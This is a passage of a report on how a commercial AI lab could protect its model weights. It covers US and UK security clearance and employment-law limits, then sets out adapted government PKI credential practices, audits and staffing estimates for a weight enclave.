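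The time a facility clearance takes isn't public. Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, that DCSA returns 67 percent of applications as incomplete. ClearanceJobs reports these average clearance times, in days, for employees of contractors.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
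| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The Performance Accountability Council gives much shorter times for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, with 40 days for Secret investigations and 60 for Top Secret. The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict, because the council counts only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, while ClearanceJobs' figures are DCSA averages for all cases. Employers should plan on the longer times, since finishing the investigation doesn't by itself give an engineer access to classified files. A temporary clearance may let some people start sooner.

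### Why a lab can't get clearances for its own weights

Under the industrial security rules, a company may request a clearance only for someone whose work on a classified contract requires access to classified information. Model weights that a lab developed with its own money don't normally count as classified information, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The lab's wish to protect those weights therefore isn't a reason for the government to investigate its staff, even if the model would be dangerous if stolen.

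A lab that has a classified contract can't simply request clearances for the engineers who work in its weight enclave. Under the eCFR rules on contractor staff, a company must request as few clearances as its classified work allows and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". The lab also can't reuse employees' clearance questionnaires, because its security officer may read them only to check that they are complete and may not share the answers within the company.

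The lab could still choose people for the enclave who already hold clearances. It would benefit somewhat from the government's vetting, but it would see only the result, not the reasons. The arrangement would also depend on the contract, because the government can end a company's facility clearance when the company no longer needs classified information.

A separate Department of Homeland Security programme lets the government share classified information with owners of critical infrastructure. It wouldn't help AI labs much, because its purpose is to tell companies about threats, so it doesn't classify a company's own files or vet everyone who handles them.

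The government could decide to clear more lab staff. According to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), the NSA is considering rules that could require clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies. It isn't clear whether these will become formal rules or who would enforce them. They would cover people who use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, a different group from those who can copy the weights. But they would be a step toward clearing people because of what a company's own research might reveal.

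### Cleared work and former spies at the labs

AI companies already do some classified work. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model found vulnerabilities within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official cautioned that finding a flaw quickly doesn't mean the model could exploit it that fast. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the NSA had been using a version of the model. Anthropic employees who worked directly on classified systems would have needed clearances, but the number of cleared staff at the major labs doesn't seem to be public.

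The labs have also hired people who know how government vetting works. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles. These people bring experience and contacts, but a former FBI agent who works for a company can't search FBI files for it.

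### What a private US employer may do

A lab can check an applicant's identity, criminal record, education and past jobs. If it hires a screening firm, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the lab must give them a copy so they can point out mistakes. The law also keeps some old information out of reports, such as arrests from more than seven years ago that didn't lead to a conviction, but that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, and most AI engineers earn far more than that.

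State laws can be stricter. In California, where several of the largest labs are based, most employers can't ask about criminal history until they make a conditional job offer. They must then consider how an offence relates to the job instead of rejecting everyone with a record.

With permission, a lab can also pay a screening firm to watch for new arrests and court cases. It can also monitor its own systems, which may be more useful because an engineer suddenly downloading unusual files at 3 a.m. is a more direct warning sign than a missed loan payment.

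AI labs can't routinely polygraph their staff, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting the tests. A lab may ask an employee to take one while it investigates a specific loss, such as a theft of model weights, if the employee had access and the lab has reasonable grounds to suspect them. Even then, it can't fire the employee based on the test result alone.

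A company also can't copy the government's citizenship rule when it hires. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. A lab that demanded a Secret clearance for a job with no classified work would probably violate the Act, because it would exclude nearly all non-citizens without a legal need.

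The law is less clear if the lab hires non-citizens but lets only citizens into the weight enclave. The act covers hiring and firing, not how an employer assigns work. Other civil rights laws do cover assignments, and they forbid discrimination based on national origin. A lab that questioned only its Chinese-born engineers about relatives abroad would risk a lawsuit. Asking everyone with access to the weights the same questions would be legally safer.

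Export rules sometimes require a lab to treat foreign staff differently. If a lab shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California, the Commerce Department treats that as an export to China, and the lab may need a licence. The rules treat citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum alike, so a lab can't use them to justify hiring only citizens.

Government policy on the models themselves has been less stable. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights, but in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, the Associated Press reported. If a similar order covered a lab's own staff, the lab might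 have to remove some of the engineers who maintain the model, even if they had passed its vetting.

### How Britain differs

British clearances also need a government-approved sponsor, so a lab in London can't request them just to protect its weights. Eligibility rules are somewhat looser than in the US. For a Security Check, the usual clearance for regular access to Secret material, Britain normally expects about five years' residence but doesn't always require citizenship.

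Private employers in Britain have less freedom to treat staff differently by nationality than those in the United States. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so it protects even someone on a temporary work visa. The act's exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security isn't limited to government bodies. A lab might try to rely on that exception to restrict access to a model that could help a hostile state, but it would have to show why narrower controls weren't enough.

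British employers can request a basic criminal record check, which shows only convictions that people must still legally disclose. Britain has no equivalent of the American polygraph act, but data protection law would make routine polygraph testing hard to justify.

### What a lab can replace

The US and Britain both punish the theft of trade secrets, which gives a lab part of the protection that secrecy laws give the government. The US Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government and up to 10 for ordinary commercial theft. Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years if the theft is linked to a foreign power. Prosecutors have to prove that the information was a trade secret, which requires the company to have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Careless access controls at a lab could therefore weaken the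 case against a thief.

| Government element | What a lab can use | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate CA, tokens and two-person rules | Its own versions | Full |
| Investigation using government files | Commercial background checks and references | Partial |
| Decision under published guidelines | Written company standards, within employment law | Partial |
| Continuous vetting | Alerts about arrests and court cases, and monitoring of work systems | Partial |
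| Routine polygraphs | Nothing comparable in the United States | None |
| Citizens-only hiring | Nothing, unless a law or government contract requires it | None |
| Prison for disclosure | Trade secret law and employment contracts | Partial |
| Government-approved facilities | Rooms built to similar standards, with private inspectors | Partial |

The most serious gap between labs and the government is probably in background investigations. A lab can build a secure room and write sensible standards, but a skilled spy with a clean criminal record and real qualifications may pass every commercial check. The government might also miss the spy, but it can check more sources.

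### Are separate credentials worth having without cleared people?

A sceptic could argue that a lab would be copying the easy half of the system. A server can use the SIPRNet token to verify that Diaz is at the keyboard, but this is reassuring mainly because the government has investigated her. If a lab issued an equally good token to a spy, its servers would accept the spy's login as valid.

Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, Constantin reports.

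But the sceptic mistakes the purpose of separate credentials. They guard against someone who steals an honest employee's login, and clearing the employee doesn't prevent that. Martin Dempsey was the country's top military officer when hackers stole his unclassified email password in 2015. Investigating him further wouldn't have made the password harder to steal. Investigating an engineer likewise wouldn't make their corporate account harder to phish.

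Issuing tokens carefully can also catch some impostors. An applicant who got a remote job with a stolen identity and a doctored video would have trouble if they had to collect a token in person and show a genuine passport. The check would not catch a foreign agent who uses a real name and real documents.

Dividing the work may protect against insiders better than imperfect vetting does. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal the weights if given the chance. If any one person can copy them, vetting that catches half the would-be thieves still leaves a risk of one in 200 for each person with access. If copying takes two people chosen at random, both must be willing, so the risk for each pair is about one in 10,000 even without vetting. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two people's intentions are unrelated. The lack of government investigators would hurt a lab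 most when a foreign service that had recruited one employee tried to recruit or plant the second as well.

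## Which practices could a commercial AI lab adopt now?

A lab could copy most of SIPRNet's credential system within months without government help, but it should change several parts. Some of the government's rules make sense only for hundreds of thousands of users, and others leave gaps that a lab with a few hundred users could close cheaply. The table lists ten practices with an assessment of each, plus one that a lab should skip.

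| Practice | Threat it stops | What replaces the government element | Main cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate root and directory for the weight enclave | An intruder who controls the corporate identity provider | A CA and account list that the lab runs itself | A second system to patch, monitor and back up | Adopt |
| A distinct token | Phishing, and malware on office computers | A commercial smart card or security key | Separate computers to use it on | Adopt |
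| In-person enrolment | Impostors, and callers who trick a help desk | A passport check by the lab's own registrar | Travel for remote staff | Adopt |
| One person checks identity, another approves | A dishonest or careless registrar | Two teams, with background checks instead of clearances | The second person's time | Adapt: apply it to every token |
| Separate administrator tokens | Theft of an administrator's everyday login | The lab's own tokens and accounts | Enough administrators to keep the two systems apart | Adopt |
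| Machine certificates | Unknown machines on the enclave's network | Automatic checks, with an employee answerable for each group of machines | Engineering time | Adapt: automate it |
| No enclave login derived from the corporate one | Back doors through resets and copied accounts | The lab's own enrolment records | Slower recovery after a lost token | Adopt, more strictly than the government |
| Custody and return rules | Lost tokens and departed staff | HR notices and employment contracts | Lockers and record-keeping | Adapt: keep tokens on site |
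| Expiry with re-enrolment | Access that nobody remembers granting | Renewal by the user's manager | Appointments | Adapt: review access more often |
| Yearly audit | Rules that staff have stopped following | An outside audit firm | Fees and staff time | Adapt: no self-assessment |
| Wiping and reissuing returned tokens | None | Nothing | Tracking every token | Leave |

These verdicts assume that the lab already keeps its weights in a restricted environment. A second login for one copy protects very little if every engineer can read other copies in cloud storage.

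### What companies already do without clearances

Aerospace firms have run similar systems for years. Several work through CertiPath (2025), a Virginia company whose bridge CA lets different companies' PKIs accept each other's certificates. The Pentagon began accepting certificates from CertiPath in 2008, according to Washington Technology's *DOD gives nod to Certipath certificates* (2008). The participants at the time included Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

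DoD's March 2025 list of approved outside PKIs still includes Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and DISA lists root CAs in their names. DoD first tested Lockheed Martin's PKI in March 2009 and retested it in December 2022, so the company has met an outside standard for well over a decade. *DoD-Approved External PKIs* notes that some partners run their PKIs only for their own organisations, as a lab would.

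These firms hold clearances for other work, so their example doesn't prove that a company with no cleared staff could do the same, but the rules they follow suggest it could. CertiPath's standard levels require the people who run a CA to be citizens of the country where it operates, or to meet an alternative such as holding a clearance. Its "commercial best practice" levels drop the citizenship and clearance rule and keep everything else. Staff still need a background check, which an ordinary screening firm can do. It covers five years of employment and police records, three years of addresses and their highest degree.

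Other companies let a customer's own employees check identities. Under IdenTrust's *DoD ECA Trusted Agent Agreement* (2026), an employer nominates a staff member as a trusted agent, who inspects each applicant's identity documents, watches the applicant sign a form, and signs a declaration that the photograph matches the person. IdenTrust, a commercial issuer, then decides whether to issue the certificate. Entrust's *Registration Authority (RA) & Local Registration Authority (LRA) Orientation Guidelines* (2025) describes a service in which the customer handles all of the registration work. It appoints local registration authorities at its sites, documents its procedures and undergoes a yearly assessment. Entrust wrote the guide for federal agencies and other organisations approved to join the federal PKI, but the same division of work would suit a lab too.

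This evidence shows that companies accept such rules as a condition of doing business, but not how carefully they follow them or how many attacks the rules have stopped.

A lab could buy certificates from a commercial issuer, but it would probably do better to run its own root certificate authority (CA). CertiPath caps the liability of its member CAs at $1,000 per transaction and $1 million for misuse of any one credential. IdenTrust makes the employer cover losses that arise from the trusted agent's work. Training a leading model can cost far more than $1 million, so the lab would bear almost the whole loss no matter who held the signing key. The available issuers also change over time, and by 2018 DoD had dropped Symantec from its list of approved vendors for contractor certificates.

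### The root, the directory and the token

The lab needs the root CA's private key only to authorise or replace the CA that issues tokens, so it can keep the key in a safe, on a device that never connects to a network. The list of accounts needs just as much care. The lab shouldn't copy it from the corporate directory, where an intruder could add an account for himself.

A good rule is that corporate systems may revoke enclave access but never grant it. For example, the HR database could send the enclave a notice when someone leaves, much as IdenTrust has its trusted agents arrange for HR departments to report departures. An intruder in the HR database could then disrupt work by locking researchers out, but couldn't use it to gain access to the enclave.

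Under CertiPath's rules on combining jobs, a CA needs a team of at least three people. Administrators maintain the CA, officers approve certificates, operators make backups and an auditor reviews the logs. An officer can't also be an administrator, and the auditor can't hold any other job. Activating the CA's key takes two people, at least one of whom must be an administrator and neither of whom can be the auditor. A team of three could meet all these rules with an officer, an auditor and an administrator who also makes the backups. Giving each of them a deputy would bring the team to six. Most could do this work part-time, as long as their other duties don't conflict with it.

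The token can be an ordinary smart card or security key. At $50 each, 340 would cost $17,000. Separate laptops for the enclave would cost more, but a researcher who plugs the token into her everyday laptop exposes it to any malware there, which could use the token as soon as she unlocks it. At $1,500 each, laptops for 300 users would cost $450,000. Opening the enclave in a window on the everyday laptop would be cheaper, but malware on that laptop could watch the screen and type commands. A lab that can't afford separate laptops for everyone should buy them for administrators first, which would cost $60,000 for 40 people.

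### Checking faces and approving tokens

CertiPath normally requires an applicant to show government photo ID, either in person or in a supervised remote session. The federal standard for such sessions requires a live operator and equipment with built-in scanners, so an ordinary video call doesn't qualify.

CertiPath also allows two shortcuts that a lab should refuse. An organisation that has checked someone's identity and worked with them since can vouch for them without another full check. A lab that did this would be relying on its original hiring process, which an impostor on staff has already passed. A person can also request a new certificate by signing the request with an existing one of the same or a higher level. That is reasonable when a researcher uses her enclave token to renew her enclave certificate. But if the lab accepted a corporate certificate for this, anyone who could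 forge corporate logins could get an enclave token.

CertiPath has stricter rules for its IceCAP smart cards, which resemble federal identity cards. It bans vouching for an applicant on the basis of an earlier check, and requires two identity documents, fingerprints and a new photograph. It also requires that nobody be able to issue a card alone, whereas the Air Force's LRAs could issue a SIPRNet token without a second person. A lab could adopt all of these rules except fingerprinting, which would create privacy obligations.

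A registrar at the researcher's site would check her passport, photograph her and send the record to an approver on another team. The approver would compare the photograph with one from her job interviews and phone her manager to confirm that she needs access. He should phone rather than use corporate chat because an intruder could reply as the manager. He should also take the manager's number from the enclave's own records, because an intruder could change the number in the corporate directory.

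The lab also has to control who appoints registrars. Entrust lets an LRA register other LRAs at the same location. This is convenient for a large agency, but in a lab it could let a dishonest registrar get around the split by appointing an accomplice to supply the second approval. Someone outside both teams, such as the head of security, should make these appointments.

### Administrators, machines and hidden routes

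An enclave administrator can create accounts for other people, so her token is more useful to a thief than a researcher's. The lab should give her a separate token for administrative work, as SIPRNet does. Different people should run the corporate identity provider and the enclave's directory, so that an intruder who compromises one administrator can't reach both. This separation is harder for a small company, which may have only two or three people who understand identity systems well and might have to hire more.

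CertiPath requires remote administrators to log in first to a bastion host, a machine with a limited interface that controls access to the CA, and then to the CA itself. This is useful because an intruder who takes over the bastion host still has to log in to the CA.

Machine certificates need the most adaptation, because a lab may have far more machines than people. Registering 10,000 accelerators by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours. The lab should instead issue a certificate automatically when a machine starts and passes a software check, and make it expire within a day or so. A stolen key would then soon be useless, even if nobody noticed the theft. Someone must still be responsible for the machines. CertiPath requires a human sponsor for each device, and a new sponsor must review whether each device they inherit should still have a certificate.

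Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to verify each other directly, without trusting the computers that host them. Chip makers have to build in some of the necessary features before they finalise a design, so a lab can't add them to the hardware it already has. The lab can start with certificates for whole servers and put its chip requirements into the next purchase contract.

A certificate shows which machine is running a job, but not that anyone approved the job. The lab therefore needs to require a signature from an enclave token before a new training program can run on the weights.

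Automated jobs are only one way a corporate login can give access to the enclave. A reset link might go to a corporate inbox, an engineer might have saved an access key in the corporate code repository, or the emergency password might be in the corporate password manager. DoD's rules leave some such routes open, since a user can sometimes get a login for a closed network by showing an unclassified card. A lab can be stricter because it has fewer systems and doesn't have to support ships at sea. It could test the separation by giving a red team full control of the corporate identity provider and asking them to reach the weights.

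### Custody, expiry and audit

SIPRNet users may take their tokens home because the military needs them to work in many places. A lab whose enclave has only a few entrances could keep the tokens in lockers at the entrances. Researchers would lose fewer tokens, and nobody could use one off-site.

CertiPath requires people to hand over their tokens before they leave a company. If the company can't get a token back, the issuer must immediately revoke the certificates as though someone had stolen the key. A lab should revoke the certificates even when it gets the token back, and then destroy the token. Reusing it would save perhaps $50 but require the kind of tracking that caused the Pentagon so much trouble.

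Commercial rules on re-enrolment vary. CertiPath requires a new identity check every three years at its high level and every twelve years at its medium level. Three years is reasonable for a lab because people's faces and passports don't change quickly. Their jobs change more quickly, so access should lapse every six months unless the user's manager renews it. Renewal would take the manager a minute and wouldn't require anyone to visit a registrar.

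CertiPath requires a yearly audit by someone independent who didn't help build or run the system. A company may use its own audit department if that department is separate enough, but it must bring in an outside firm at least every third year. This is better than the Air Force's practice of accepting a checklist signed by the registrar's own commander.

The auditor should start from the payroll records of people who have left and check that none of their certificates or sessions still work. Checking only current staff, as the Pentagon's inspector general did, would miss these credentials.

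### How many staff would this take?

Suppose 300 people use the enclave, and 40 of them hold a second token for administration. That makes 340 tokens. This is a generous number, since RAND would allow at most 170 people at SL3. The registrars' yearly work is roughly:

events = N/3 + 2tN + pN + fN

N is the number of tokens, and a third of the certificates come up for renewal each year. The lab replaces a share t of the token holders each year, and each replacement involves one returned token and one new one. Users need p PIN resets per token, and a share f of the tokens fail or go missing. The formula slightly overcounts because some people leave before their certificates expire.

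If t is 0.2, p is 0.5 and f is 0.05, the lab has about 113 renewals, 136 issues and returns, 170 PIN resets and 17 failures or losses, for a total of 436 events. At 30 minutes each, they take 218 hours. These rates are all assumptions, so they are worth varying.

| Assumptions | Events a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 436 | 218 |
| Fewer changes: t = 0.1, p = 0.2, f = 0.02 | 256 | 128 |
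| Staff turnover doubles: t = 0.4 | 572 | 286 |
| Everyone renews every year | 663 | 332 |
| Much worse: t = 0.4, p = 1, f = 0.15 | 776 | 388 |
| Much worse, and each event takes an hour | 776 | 776 |

A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so even the last case would take less than half of one person's time. In the base case, a second approver spending 15 minutes on each new token, renewal and replacement would add only about 50 hours.

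Each site needs at least two registrars. The base case works out at fewer than two events per working day, but their timing is unpredictable, and a researcher who locks her token can't wait for the only registrar to return from holiday. A lab with three sites would therefore need six registrars, each spending only about 36 hours a year on the work. At these rates, the work wouldn't fill two full-time jobs until the lab had about 5,600 tokens.

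Staffing a desk day and night would take about five people per site, because a year has 8,760 hours. An on-call registrar would be much cheaper if the lab can accept a wait of an hour or two at night.

A lab could enroll people for credentials at only one or two sites. The Air Force PKI System Program Office is closing most of its issuing sites after repeated poor audits, and registrars who do the job for only 36 hours a year don't get very good at it. With fewer sites, a few researchers would have to travel, but the registrars would get more practice and the auditor would have fewer places to inspect.

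### Would it slow researchers down?

The daily login would take more time than enrolment. If the second login takes each of the 300 users one extra minute per working day, the total is 1,250 hours a year, nearly six times the registrars' work in the base case. A lab should therefore put more effort into making the login quick than into shortening appointments. One login could cover a whole work session, and users would touch the token again only for dangerous actions such as copying weights.

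The larger drawback is probably that researchers can no longer work the way they prefer. They may have to wait for someone to approve a program, or use a separate computer without their usual tools. There doesn't seem to be a public measurement of how much this slows AI research. If the delays are bad enough, researchers will look for ways around them, and someone may copy a model to a more convenient system outside the enclave, leaving the weights less safe than they were without the extra security.

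The best remedy is to keep work out of the enclave when it doesn't need the most valuable weights, which also reduces the number of people who need tokens. Researchers can test many ideas on smaller models first. Thiergart and colleagues take the same approach to AI-run experiments, and they don't require full human review of the code outside the enclaves. Some research, such as studying the internal workings of the largest models, does need direct access and will be slower.

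### Remote staff and new hires

Someone who works from home can use the company's ordinary systems but shouldn't be able to connect to the enclave from there. Thiergart and colleagues allow remote offices, for example in San Francisco, to connect to the protected network if they are built to the same physical standards as the main site. A home office couldn't meet those standards. A lab that isn't aiming for SL5 could accept a simpler locked room in each office.

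Enrolment is easier to arrange. If 30 of the 300 users live far from a registrar and each travels once every three years, the lab pays for about ten trips a year, which comes to $15,000 a year at $1,500 a trip. The trip also lets the lab meet in person people it has hired entirely over video.

Rapid hiring wouldn't overwhelm the registrars. If the lab doubled in size within a year, the 340 additional tokens would take about 170 hours to issue. Background checks would cause longer delays, but new employees can work outside the enclave until their checks are complete. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting only with extra safeguards.

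Under the SL5 draft, staff at the upper sensitivity levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and those with the most access must accept restrictions that apply after they leave the company. Some good candidates may dislike these conditions, and a lab that applied them to every engineer could lose people to competitors. It could avoid most of this problem by applying the strictest terms only to the few people who can copy the weights.

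### Executives who want an exception

Senior people, in the military as elsewhere, are often the least patient with security rules and the most able to get around them. In 2015 DoD issued a memorandum on giving Army senior leaders a second SIPRNet token. It incorporated the memorandum into its 2023 instruction on certificates, which also sets criteria for giving alternate tokens to generals, admirals, senior civilians and their staff. Written criteria are better than informal exceptions from the help desk because an auditor can check whether officials followed them.

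The Department of the Air Force lets systems use passwords instead of certificates or two-factor login in six situations, including closed networks, test laboratories, emergency accounts and places with poor communications. None of the six depends on the user's rank. The department's manual also marks many requirements with a code that shows how senior an official must be to waive them, while CertiPath allows no waivers.

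A lab's chief executive rarely needs to handle model weights and can use the model through the same interface as everyone else. The simplest rule is to give executives an enclave account only if their work requires one, and to enrol them like any other user. If the lab allows exceptions, it should name in advance who can grant them, set an end date for each one and report them to the board. The person who grants an exception shouldn't work for the executive who asks for it.

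### What to do first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly with a coordinated effort, while securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Separate credentials mostly belong in the quick group. The following order would be sensible for a lab of the size in the example, and the times given are rough guesses.

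1. List every route from a corporate login to the weights, including resets, copied accounts, automated jobs and emergency passwords. This takes a few weeks and costs almost nothing, and the lab can close some routes at once.
2. Set up the new root and directory, and move the administrators and the people who approve access to weights onto separate tokens and computers. This could take two or three months.
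3. Require a signature from an enclave token before any new program can run on the weights.
4. Enrol the remaining users in person, and then stop the enclave from accepting corporate logins. Together with the signing requirement, this might take another six months.
5. Bring in outside auditors and friendly attackers, and fix what they find.
6. Extend machine certificates to every server, and later to individual chips.

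Administrators come first because any one of them could undo the protection for everyone else. Issuing their 40 administration tokens, out of 340 in total, takes about 12 percent of the work and gives the lab much of the benefit. Program signing comes before general enrolment because an intruder could otherwise avoid the new tokens by submitting a job.

The lab should start arranging suitable buildings and hardware while it works through this list, because they take a long time to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they have already arranged both.

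### Which government failures to guard against first

The worst government losses came from insiders who used their own access, and a second token wouldn't have stopped them. A lab should therefore introduce two-person approval for copying weights, and a limit on how much data can leave, at the same time as the administrators' tokens. Thiergart and colleagues require any two-person operation on weights to include at least one of the most thoroughly vetted staff. They also cite federal guidance that organisations should consider rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two dishonest colleagues to arrange to work together.

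The lab should have monitoring working before it moves the weights into the enclave, to avoid repeating the CIA's mistake with DevLAN, a separate network that nobody monitored properly. The people who watch the logs should be unable to edit them and should not report to the enclave's administrators.

Another early priority is making sure that cancelled logins stop working. On SIPRNet, some certificates stayed valid after their tokens were terminated. A lab with 340 tokens could compare its valid certificates with its list of current users every day. When it cancels a login, it should also disable the account and close any open sessions, which could take minutes instead of the hours a revocation list takes. CertiPath lets a system owner accept a certificate whose status can't be checked, if they knowingly take the risk. The weight enclave should refuse such logins and rely on a tested emergency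 procedure when the checking service fails.

To avoid the kind of delay the NSA had with two-stage logins, a lab can set a date when the old administrator logins stop working, whether or not everyone has switched to the new ones.

One spreadsheet and a locked cupboard should be enough for a lab to manage 340 tokens that it does not reuse. The lab does not need to plan yet for the problems the Pentagon has had with lost inventory and missing invoices.
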